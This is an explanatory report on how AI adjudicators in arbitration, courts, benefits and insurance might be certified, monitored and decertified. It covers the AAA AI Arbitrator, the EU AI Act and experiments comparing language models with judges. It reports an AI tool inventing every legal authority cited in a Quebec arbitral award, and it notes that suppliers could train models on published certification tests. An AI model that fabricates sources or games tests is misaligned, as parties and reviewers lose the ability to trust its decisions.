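# Certifying and Decertifying AI Adjudicators

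## What AI adjudicators are and what certifying one involves

An AI adjudicator is an automated system that decides a dispute or a claim, or drafts the decision for a human to sign. Adjudication means finding the facts of a case, applying rules to them and announcing an outcome that binds the people concerned. Judges, officials who rule on unemployment claims, and health insurance reviewers who decide whether a policy covers an operation all do this. Certifying an AI adjudicator means stating, based on some evidence, that a particular system may decide a particular class of cases, and decertifying it means withdrawing that statement.

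Arbitration is a private form of adjudication in which the parties agree to have a neutral third person, the arbitrator, decide their dispute. They often agree to this in a contract signed long before the dispute arises. The arbitrator's decision is called an award, and courts will normally enforce it.

In an appeal, a reviewer looks at a decision again and may overturn it, which is called a reversal. Arbitration mostly lacks this step. The law firm Gluckstein explains in *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator* that parties who agree to binding arbitration generally give up the right to appeal, and that in Quebec the loser can only ask a court to annul the award on one of five narrow grounds. US law is similar. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, points out in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that under the Federal Arbitration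 Act of 1925 courts can set an award aside only if the arbitrator exceeded the powers granted, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the reasoning. So a low annulment rate is weak evidence that an arbitrator's awards are correct, and an arbitration service that wants to learn from reversals has to build its own appeal stage.

### From drafting to deciding alone

AI adjudicators differ most in how much they leave to a human. An undated design document, *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*, specifies an imaginary dispute service that covers most of the range. In the most cautious arrangements, the AI summarises evidence, identifies the issues or drafts a decision, and a human makes the final determination. In others, one AI decides and a second checks its work, or three models drawn at random from a list vote on the outcome. The arrangement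 that leaves least to a human has a single model decide by itself, which the document recommends only for routine, low-stakes, high-volume disputes. Even then, the system escalates some cases to a human, such as when the rules have a gap, the sum exceeds the AI's limit, a party requests human review, or the AI's stated confidence falls below the document's threshold of 0.8.

Who signed a decision is a poor guide to where the case falls on this range. On April 22, 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award issued by a human arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator's AI tool had invented legal citations, and Gluckstein notes that three of them were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's reasoning. The court accepted that AI may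 assist an arbitrator but held that it must not drive the decision. Although a human had formally decided the case, the arbitrator had in substance delegated the core of the job to AI.

Some suppliers openly aim to replace human arbitrators entirely. The start-up Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus.ai for this purpose in February 2025, promising a decision within 72 hours for $10,000, compared with an average cost of $100,000, according to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025). It is doubtful that a US court would enforce such a decision. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes that awards made with no human involvement are unenforceable under the current Federal Arbitration Act. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, also told Bloomberg Government that their enforceability was questionable, but she raised the counterargument that the Act requires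 courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and the parties may have agreed to an AI arbitrator.

### Systems in use in late 2026

Arbitral bodies have only recently begun using AI adjudicators, and on a small scale. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* drafts awards in two-party, documents-only construction and commercial cases, and a human arbitrator revises and issues them. As of March 2026, it had not yet produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Mayer Brown (2025) described the tool as the first of its kind from a major arbitral institution. By then, several other institutions, including the arbitration bodies of Stockholm and Vienna, had issued guidelines on AI.

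*Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that people will not know when it reviews their cases.

Benefit agencies have gone further, with mixed results. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) sorts US state agencies' tools into three waves: fraud detection, then chatbots, then help with adjudication itself. One state said its system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog of claims in a month. Michigan's automated fraud detector, an earlier system, accused nearly 40,000 applicants of fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. The existing process is flawed too. Ho and colleagues note that in 2023, nearly half of agencies' denials of food assistance were improper or lacked adequate notice. An AI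 adjudicator could make many mistakes and still improve on that, or it could do much worse, and the paper found that rigorous evaluation was "sorely lacking".

Health insurers are the heaviest users of the four. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, cites a survey in which 84% of them used AI or machine learning, most of them for utilization management (checking whether care is necessary) and prior authorization (approving treatment in advance). The figure does not show what share of denials a machine issued with no human involved, which would matter more here. Insurers long used AI to process claims after treatment, and PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes its spread into decisions about which treatments to approve beforehand. Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, is testing AI preapproval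 for several services. Federal officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients told Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that the trial had been "horrendous" so far.

Online marketplaces are the nearest existing model for a service that handles a very large number of small cases. eBay, PayPal and Alibaba resolve narrow types of dispute between their own users cheaply and in bulk, though *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* adds that people often see these services as favouring the platform.

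Consent varies widely across these settings. The American Arbitration Association uses its tool on a case only if both sides opt in, but a patient waiting for approval of a scan or a worker claiming unemployment benefits usually has no say in who or what decides.

### Who does what

Four roles recur in any dispute service that uses AI adjudicators, and a certificate means different things depending on who holds which.

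The pool operator runs the service and decides which adjudicators are in the pool, the list from which one or more are assigned to each case. The supplier provides or runs the AI adjudicator. It may be a separate company that knows far more about the system than the operator does and has a commercial interest in keeping it in the pool. The parties bring the dispute and are affected by the outcome. The reviewer hears appeals and may be a human, a panel or, for some minor cases, a different AI.

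A conflict of interest arises when one organisation holds several roles. A health insurer that runs its own coverage algorithm is the operator, may also be the supplier, and pays if the patient wins. A marketplace that judges complaints against its best sellers has a milder conflict of the same kind. An outside certifier can help, but then somebody has to vouch for the certifier. *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* lists a few ways to establish that initial trust, such as relying on a regulator, a consortium of the first participants, or certifiers who already have a reputation in another field.

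### The life of a certificate

A certificate is a statement by the pool operator or a third party that a named version of an AI adjudicator may decide a named class of cases until a given date. Certification begins with an admission test, in which the candidate decides a set of disputes and the operator compares the results with answers it has reason to trust. *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* suggests using invented disputes or the candidate's record in another kind of adjudication. Because neither is a record of deciding cases in the service itself, the document predicts more escalation to humans in the early period.

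A candidate that reaches the pass mark for admission enters the pool. A pass mark is the value of a metric at which the operator admits, reviews or removes an adjudicator, so there may be several. The certificate covers only an exact version of the system, which the operator identifies by a digital fingerprint of the model's learned parameters and its settings. A product name is not precise enough, because a supplier can replace the system without changing the name. The certification record also states which rules the system may apply, what outcomes it may order and how much money may be at stake.

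An AI adjudicator starts with a small scope, which in the document's example means a $10,000 limit, a narrow set of dispute types and a human making every final decision. The operator can raise the limit, add dispute types and eventually let the AI decide alone after N disputes with a reversal rate below X percent and T months without a major failure. The document does not specify N, X or T, and choosing them is much of the difficulty of certification.

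Once an adjudicator is at work, the operator monitors it, usually with four metrics:

- **Appeals:** the appeal rate is the share of decisions that a party appeals.
- **Reversals:** the reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer overturns.
- **Calibration:** this is the match between the confidence an adjudicator states and how often it is right.
- **Bias:** bias metrics compare how an adjudicator treats different groups of parties, for example in how often they win.

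The reversal rate is easy to misread because it is the share of appealed decisions, not of all decisions, that reviewers overturn. The share of all decisions that reviewers overturn is much smaller, and this report calls it reversals per decision. Both numbers depend on who chooses to appeal. An operator can avoid that dependence by reviewing an audit sample, which is a set of decisions drawn at random whether or not anyone complained.

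The document calls for certificates to be renewed every year and after any material change, meaning a change to the adjudicator or its use large enough that the old test results may no longer hold. A case already under way stays with the version that was certified when the case was assigned, so a supplier cannot swap in an update halfway through.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the operator can suspend the adjudicator, which stops it from taking new cases while the operator investigates. The adjudicator may return afterwards. Decertification withdraws the certificate and removes the adjudicator from the pool. The document allows decertification for poor performance, bias or a breach of integrity, after notice and a chance to respond.

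### A service with 40 adjudicators

Suppose a dispute service uses 40 AI adjudicators from eight suppliers for documents-only claims of up to $10,000 between small businesses and their customers. The operator assigns cases at random, so the difficulty of the adjudicators' caseloads differs only by chance. Each adjudicator decides 1,000 cases a year without a human signatory, not counting those it escalates. Either party may appeal to a human reviewer. The operator also pays human reviewers to examine 100 randomly chosen decisions from each adjudicator every year.

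| Per year | One typical adjudicator | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals (appeal rate 5%) | 50 | 2,000 |
| Reversals (reversal rate 20%) | 10 | 400 |
| Reversals per decision | 1% | 1% |
| Audit sample | 100 | 4,000 |

The same record can thus look poor or excellent. A critic can say that reviewers overturn one in five appealed decisions, and the operator can reply that 99% of all decisions stand. Both are correct, but neither figure shows how many of the 950 unappealed decisions were wrong.

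### What the certificate should cover

People who agree on this vocabulary still disagree about what the operator should certify. Some want it to certify the model by testing each version, keeping a record of its decisions, and admitting it to the pool or removing it based on the numbers. Others think a model cannot be held responsible for anything, so they would certify the arbitrator who signs the decision and the institution behind it, and treat the AI as one of the tools that the arbitrator and institution use. A more permissive position is that the operator should certify nothing, but disclose which model will decide and what is known about its record, and let the parties choose.

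The argument for certifying models depends heavily on measurement. If appeals mostly reflect which parties have the time and money to complain, appeal and reversal rates may rank adjudicators wrongly. If stated confidence does not track accuracy, a rule that escalates doubtful cases will send the wrong ones to humans. Bias is even harder to measure, since a difference in win rates between two groups may come from the adjudicator or from the cases each group brings, and the right outcome is often disputed. If these measures are unreliable, the argument for certifying people becomes stronger, but only if human signatories catch the errors that the measures miss. The argument for disclosure becomes weaker, because the parties would be using the same measures to choose an adjudicator.

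Other disagreements would remain even with perfect measurements. Somebody has to set the pass mark and decide whether to compare an AI adjudicator with an ideal judge or with the overworked official it replaces. Suppliers change their models often, and if every update voids the certificate, a model may spend more time in testing than in service. Decertifying an adjudicator raises questions of fairness as well as accuracy. Its supplier may lose its business over a run of bad luck, and the parties to past cases may want to know whether the decisions still stand.

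## The case for certifying the model on its measured record

An operator can test a model far more thoroughly than anyone can test a judge. A judge cannot forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed, and few judges would agree to be tested on 2,000 disputes. A model can do both cheaply. *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* puts the 2024 cost of processing a complex set of documents and producing a structured decision at between $0.10 and $10, compared with $200 to $2,000 or more for a human. The case for certifying models rests on an operator's ability to find out how well a particular model judges, and does not assume that models judge better than people.

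The size of the test matters because errors may be rare. If an adjudicator decides 5% of cases wrongly, a test of 100 cases would measure that rate only to within about four percentage points, which is too rough to distinguish it from an adjudicator that gets 8% wrong. With 2,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about one point. The service with 40 adjudicators could give all of them the same 2,000 disputes, so that none looked good because it had drawn easy cases. The service could then swap the parties' names or the order of the evidence and run the disputes again. Some outcomes might change because of the model's randomness rather than the swap, and repeating the unaltered cases would show how much randomness there was.

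A model's uniformity makes it easy to test, but it also means the model repeats its mistakes. While a judge's odd view of late deliveries affects only that judge's cases, a model with the same view applies it in all of its 1,000 cases a year. Other AI adjudicators may share the view if their suppliers built on the same underlying model. Supporters of certification can reply that consistent mistakes are the easiest to find, which is true if the test includes late deliveries.

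### Judges and models on the same cases

Judges rarely agree to take part in experiments, so direct comparisons between judges and language models are scarce. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran made two by giving models the materials from earlier experiments on US federal judges.

The first concerned a war crimes appeal. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times on a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 judges and 91 law students. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, a legally irrelevant factor, and whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had. Sympathy swayed the judges, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. When the precedent favoured upholding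 the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while 40% of the judges did.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so anyone who assessed them by reading their opinions would have missed its influence. Only the controlled comparison exposed it. This is probably the best piece of evidence for measuring how adjudicators decide rather than reading their explanations, and it applies to models as much as to people.

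The comparison was not quite equal, because the trial judgment ran to roughly 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o to take in, and the model worked from a summary it had written itself. GPT-4o upheld convictions more often than the students did when the precedent favoured reversal, though the difference could be due to chance.

The second experiment was closer to a court's everyday work. A driver had severely injured a friend in a car accident, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, under which the victim would get the full $750,000. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. Klerman and Spamann had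 given each of 61 federal judges one of eight versions of the case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each version 25 times on GPT-5, which chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

| Share of judges who applied the correct law | Sympathetic plaintiff | Sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming court, no cap | 100% | 75% |
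| Wyoming court, cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota court, no cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota court, cap | 18% | 33% |

With an average of about eight judges per cell, the individual percentages are rough, but the judges do not seem to have been guessing. Many apparently disliked the cap. Only 31% applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have been trying to do justice to a badly injured woman, and that South Dakota's flexible standard arguably let them do so. If so, some of the "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the experimenters' reading of the law.

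How much this matters depends on the service. Following the rules is most of the job when two businesses have accepted them for claims under $10,000, but it may not be in a court that applies broad standards to people who never chose them. In discussing their first experiment in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) concluded that AI should support human judging rather than replicate it entirely.

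The 200 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they were 25 repetitions of eight versions of one dispute. A perfect score on 200 different disputes would imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1.5%. These runs show that GPT-5 is consistent on one dispute, but they reveal little about how it would handle others, such as an argument over a faulty boiler. Even so, the experiment shows more about GPT-5 than about any of the judges. Each judge decided one version once, so the results describe federal judges as a group and can't be used to choose which of the 61 belong in a pool.

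The experiment also supports certifying exact model versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but some older models that do not reason step by step did slightly worse than the judges, and GPT-4o tended to avoid the damages cap much as the judges had. A certificate for "GPT" would have covered both GPT-4o and GPT-5. An admission test should also ask the same questions more than once. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), who gave several models the same legal disputes repeatedly. Some models gave inconsistent answers on up to half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero.

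### From test results to a certificate

The most detailed published scheme for certifying models is the design sketch introduced earlier, *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*. Its certification record lists the certifier, the scope and date of the certificate, and the organisation that runs the model. It identifies the model version by a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model's weights or settings. The record includes an expiry date only "if applicable", which is odd because the scheme requires annual renewal.

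Besides the limits on rules, outcomes and money, the record lists the kinds of evidence the model can process, the maximum number of parties, and the outcomes that only a human may order. Rules that depend on words such as "reasonable" or "fair" go to a human unless the rule set defines those words in practical terms. South Dakota's "most significant relationship" test would probably go to a human for the same reason, so the operator would not have to decide whether GPT-5 or the judges had applied it properly.

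Much of the scheme is meant to make the record trustworthy. Before each case, the operator records a hash of everything the model will read. The model then runs without network access, or with access only to approved addresses. The operator signs the decision and adds it to a log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. The log includes the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), so a reviewer can rerun the case and should get the same result.

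An operator can promise that more easily for a model on its own computers than for one rented from a supplier. It cannot compute a hash of weights it never sees, and the supplier may not expose the relevant settings. Posner and Saran, for example, could not change GPT-5's randomness setting and had to use the default. To certify a rented model, the operator must either accept the supplier's word about which version is running or insist that the supplier let an outside certifier check.

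A new adjudicator has no record to certify. The sketch describes an admission test and a narrow starting scope only for the launch of the whole service, when no adjudicator has a record, but the same steps would suit a newcomer to an established pool. In the service with 40 adjudicators, a new model could first decide invented disputes, then draft decisions in a few hundred real claims while a human decided each claim without seeing the draft. The operator would compare the drafts with the human decisions and, if satisfied, let the model decide the smallest claims alone.

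After admission, the operator reviews each adjudicator on the four metrics quarterly or annually. It logs appeals and reversals separately for each rule, so it could withdraw a model's permission to apply a rule the model handles badly without revoking the rest of the certificate. Each renewal requires a new evaluation against the service's standards.

A governing body certifies and decertifies adjudicators. It may not intervene in individual disputes, and no single class of participants may dominate it. It publishes the list of adjudicators with their metrics and submits to periodic outside audits. To limit shared mistakes, each randomly drawn panel must include models from at least two operators. This helps less if both operators rent the same model.

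Nobody has shown that the scheme works. It is a specification, and its author left most of the performance standards blank.

### What European bodies would check

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation then with 47 member states, considered certifying judicial AI well before GPT-4o or GPT-5 existed. Its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) had adopted an ethical charter on AI in 2018 and wanted a way to put it into practice. In *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, a feasibility study for CEPEJ, Quiniou (2020) proposed examining how machine-learning systems learn, what data they use, and whether their results harm fundamental rights.

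Under the proposed checks, a certifier would test for discrimination by changing one detail at a time, such as a surname, home address or family situation, and comparing the results. To check privacy, it would search the data for the names of parties and their lawyers. It would also confirm that defendants learn that AI is used in their case and that those who opt out get a judge. Suppliers would disclose their source code in confidence. If nobody could adequately explain how a system reached its results, the organisation offering it would have to appoint an independent AI officer to oversee it.

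None of the indicators that Quiniou derives from the charter's five principles measures how often a system decides correctly. A system that got a third of its cases wrong could in principle pass, as long as its errors were not discriminatory and its data were well kept. A system with an excellent record of decisions could also fail because its supplier had trained it on unredacted judgments. An operator who cares about both accuracy and the charter's principles therefore needs to test for each.

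Quiniou also argued that certification has to be continuous. A machine-learning system changes as it learns, so a certifier can give lasting approval only to what stays fixed, such as the data sources and the initial learning method. The AI officer, or a simpler rule-based program attached to the system, would keep checking that the system still met the criteria, and an inspection team could suspend or withdraw the certificate. Freezing the version, as the design sketch does, solves part of this problem, because a model with fixed weights does not learn from the cases it decides. Monitoring is still necessary because the disputes change, and a model that passed its test on paper invoices may do badly once people start submitting screenshots of chats.

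CEPEJ never built the scheme. In June 2021 it postponed a roadmap for certification after discussions with the European Commission, which had proposed an AI law. That December, CEPEJ (2021) chose to develop an assessment tool "instead of further pursuing a fully-fledged labelling initiative". The resulting *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) has 29 questions that court managers answer themselves, ideally before they buy or build a system. Some answers produce a warning to reconsider deployment, but no outside body has to approve the system.

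Four countries tried the questionnaire in 2024. According to *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025), Spain assessed a speech-to-text system, Estonia a court transcription system, France a tool that removes identities from published judgments, and Italy one that assigns criminal cases. None of these systems decides disputes or drafts decisions. Several participants said that some questions suited riskier systems than theirs, and Quiniou recommended trying the questionnaire on such systems next.

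The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the law that CEPEJ was waiting for. It classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts of a case. AI used in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, is also high-risk if it does similar work and the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as anonymising judgments, are generally not high-risk. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision.

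For this class of system, the provider, usually the supplier, assesses its own conformity. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules. No independent body has to test the system first, although regulators can investigate later, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for adjudication.

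This is much weaker than the certification considered in the feasibility study. Quiniou considered self-assessment alone insufficient for judicial AI and thought CE marking better suited to finished products than to systems that evolve. CEPEJ had set its own label aside partly because it expected the EU to make certification compulsory. The EU made an assessment compulsory, but it put suppliers in charge of assessing their own adjudication systems.

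*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For courts and dispute resolution, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. A pool operator in the EU that wants independent test results before then will have to arrange them itself, and the Act will not provide them after that date either.

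### Credentials without a track record

A more recent proposal, *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), covers disputes between US businesses whose AI agents buy and sell for them. Under its Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, AI panels decide disputes over transactions worth up to $1,000, usually within four hours, and humans decide larger ones. In one example, an agent books a hotel in Portland, Maine, for a customer who wanted Portland, Oregon, but did not name the state. The AI panel returns 70% of the price to the customer.

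The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal standing there, and the current version expires on March 8, 2027. Stone, its only author, works at SwarmSync.AI, the company that would choose the pool.

SwarmSync would publish a list of vetted arbitrators, both human and AI. A verifiable random function would pick from the list for each dispute, so that neither side could influence the choice and anyone could check afterwards that the draw was not rigged. Every arbitrator must hold a digital credential, signed by a trusted registry, with a start date, an end date and a statement of qualifications. Human arbitrators list their licences to practise law where relevant. AI panels supply a record of the model's provenance and a model card, which is the supplier's description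 of the model and its intended uses.

The credential is better dated than the design sketch's certificate, but much less evidence supports it. Stone does not require an AI arbitrator to pass an admission test or reach any level of accuracy, but does recommend periodically checking a random sample of rulings against an independent panel to guard against collusion. The operator could also use that sample to test accuracy.

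### Who certifies the first certifier

Certification seems to lead to an endless regress, because someone must vouch for the certifier, and someone else for that person. The design sketch's three starting points (a regulator, the founding participants, or certifiers known from another field) all rely on trust that comes from somewhere else. Critics may reasonably ask why a reputation for certifying cybersecurity, for example, should carry over to judging.

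Human institutions face the same regress and stop it by law or agreement. No earlier judge certifies the first judges of a new court, for example. Quiniou's preferred model was the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets binding quality standards for medicines in 39 countries and is based on a 1964 convention between states. A private dispute service can rely on a contract in which the parties accept its certifier. These arrangements establish who has the authority to certify, but not whether the certifier is competent.

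On that second question, measurement has an advantage because other people can repeat it. If the certifier keeps the exact version of the model, the test disputes and the answers, a rival certifier or an aggrieved supplier can run the test again. Nobody can recheck a bar association's opinion of a lawyer's judgment that way. The operator can also score the certifier without needing a second one. If a certifier estimates that an adjudicator will get 3% of cases wrong, and human reviewers then find errors in 9% of a large audit sample, the operator has good reason to doubt that certifier's next estimate.

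However, suppliers can train their models on any test that a certifier publishes. Posner and Saran used experimental materials instead of published court cases partly because a model's training data might already include the outcomes of those cases. A certifier can keep the disputes in its current test secret and release them once it has replaced them. Outsiders can then check earlier certificates, but they must wait to check current ones.

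The answer key is a harder problem, because somebody has to decide the right outcome of each test dispute, and rerunning the test cannot correct a mistake in the key. Klerman and Spamann assumed in their key that South Dakota's standard pointed to a single state, but Posner and Saran are not certain that it does. The operator could limit the test to disputes on which several experts, working separately, reach the same outcome. The certificate would then be based on the easier cases, while parties are probably more likely to appeal those on which experts would disagree. For those cases, the operator would still depend on people whose judgment it has not measured.

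## The case for certifying the human arbitrator and the institution

Those who would certify people instead of models can point to the American Arbitration Association, which makes the arbitrator who signs an award responsible for it. Diana Didia, the association's chief technology officer, said "The goal is not to automate justice" at the end of a presentation to a UN trade law meeting (Didia 2026, *Practical Exposure to AI*).

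This accountability is weaker than it sounds, because in the US a losing party generally cannot sue an arbitrator for deciding wrongly. Still, an arbitrator can lose future appointments and an institution can lose customers, while a model faces no comparable threat. Certifying people also has a practical advantage, since their certificate need not lapse every time a supplier updates its software, provided that they actually catch the software's errors.

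### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The association's AI Arbitrator is the most developed example. Its American Arbitration Association product page describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Both parties opt in. If either declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
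3. The AI writes an overview of the case with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties send the arbitrator their comments on it.
4. The AI summarises and then analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summaries and gives feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The service began with construction disputes in November 2025 and added commercial ones later. It decides on documents alone, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*, it accepts only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California.

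The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) calls the parties "the first level of human oversight". They have the strongest reason to look for mistakes, and they can object if the AI misreads an invoice in a summary. But they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a precedent that the AI invents in the draft.

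The product page and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) give different accounts of how much the arbitrator decides. According to the product page, the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. Both accounts can be true, but the arbitrator's role in the second is more like reviewing a colleague's judgment than using a database.

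The institution's own safeguards are training and supervision. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) promises arbitrators special training in reviewing AI analyses and describes an AI Governance Committee that oversees compliance, ethics and the model's outputs. It makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any deficiency before issuing the award. It does not mention a test that arbitrators must pass.

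The association trained the tool on its own construction awards (more than 1,500, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG) and refined it with help from construction arbitrators and the consultancy McKinsey. Courts rarely correct awards, so the training set presumably includes any mistakes in them.

The published results are about speed and cost. Before the launch, the association reported that cases in early testing finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The product page now lists savings of 35–45%. Neither page gives the number of cases behind these figures or what the association compared them with.

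No published figures show how many cases the AI Arbitrator has handled through to an award, how often human arbitrators changed the outcome in its draft, or how many awards losing parties have challenged. The law firm Travers Smith remarked that parties would want to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. The American Arbitration Association says in material on its guardrails that it evaluates the tool for reliability and bias, so it may already hold some of these numbers. For now, a business deciding whether to opt in has to rely on the institution's reputation.

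### What the Quebec court objected to

The Canadian annulment described earlier shows what happens when an arbitrator signs a decision without doing the work. The Quebec Superior Court's judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care home's claim for about C$1.2 million against a Montreal health authority. The contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the care home's association sent the notice in August 2024. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

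That outcome was legally defensible. The care home argued that a contract cannot shorten Quebec's three-year limitation period, but Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed. The Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. An operator who scored adjudicators on outcomes might well have marked this award correct, even though another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way.

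The judge annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had produced it. Nobody had direct proof that the arbitrator used AI, so the judge inferred it from the citations, over the health authority's objection that the court had no expert evidence. The award's own reasoning relied on five authorities: an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitral award that did not exist. (Gluckstein's count of three apparently covers only the court decisions.) Since every authority was fictitious, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and given up checking the result.

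The legal ground was a breach of the agreed procedure, because the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to that person's decision. The judge also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, public confidence in arbitration, and the value of writing one's own reasons. Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it, and an arbitrator who starts from finished reasons loses that chance to discover a mistake.

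An arbitrator may still use clerks, research assistants and translators, but must stay responsible for the drafting. The judge also left open the possibility that an award with false citations could stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important point. In an ordinary appeal, where a reviewer can examine the merits, a correct decision might stand despite the breach.

The ruling probably does not threaten the AI Arbitrator directly, because parties who opt in have agreed to a procedure that includes an AI draft. But the point about writing still applies, because an arbitrator who edits a competent draft may never struggle to write the paragraph that would have revealed a problem.

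Two of the judgment's claims about AI are weaker, though its outcome does not depend on either. It describes computer programs as following programmed logic to a predetermined result, which poorly describes language models that answer the same legal question differently on different days. It also assumes that anything entered into an AI tool may resurface for other users, but that depends on the supplier and the contract.

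The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days but made no order about the old arbitrator's place on the list of ten. If the certificate belongs to the person, someone other than the court has to decide whether an arbitrator who signs such an award keeps it.

### Whether only a human may decide

Some people would reject an AI adjudicator even if it made no mistakes. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which the Quebec Superior Court quotes, forbid judges to delegate decisions to assistants or computer programs "regardless of their capabilities", so the ban applies however accurate the program is. Under the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline, which is similar in spirit, arbitrators may use AI, but they should not give up their decision-making power, and they remain responsible for the whole award.

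Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but even then the person can generally demand human intervention and contest the decision. The word "solely" matters because a token human signature might seem to take a decision outside the rule.

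The moral argument is partly that a person whose claim fails is owed attention from whoever rejects it, and a model that processes a statement arguably does not attend to anyone. The law professor Richard Re, in a 2024 article that the Quebec judgment quotes, also notes that people expect the deciding court itself to justify its decision, so a justification that somebody else could have supplied is not enough.

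However, the reasons people give for their decisions are not reliable enough evidence of their thinking to support this argument. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote their own reasons but left out the sympathy that had swayed them.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected a general right to have a human decide. Huq found that such a right could not be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, by the need for individual treatment, or by harm to others. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly one made by a system that meets enforceable standards of accuracy, fairness and privacy. That position is much closer to certifying models.

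Consent seems to settle the easier cases. Two businesses arguing over $8,000 can reasonably prefer a quick decision from a model to a slow one from a person, and their choice doesn't seem to wrong anyone. A patient who never agreed to let a model decide has a better claim to a human, but the patient needs someone who will read the file and is free to disagree with the model. The right to a human protects very little if a doctor can satisfy it by approving denials without reading them.

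### Whether reviewers catch the errors

*The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment* (2026), published on the association's website, defends the tool against the worry that arbitrators will "rubber-stamp" its drafts. It argues that they will probably be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true for the first few dozen cases, but experiments on other professionals give less reason to expect the same vigilance by the thousandth.

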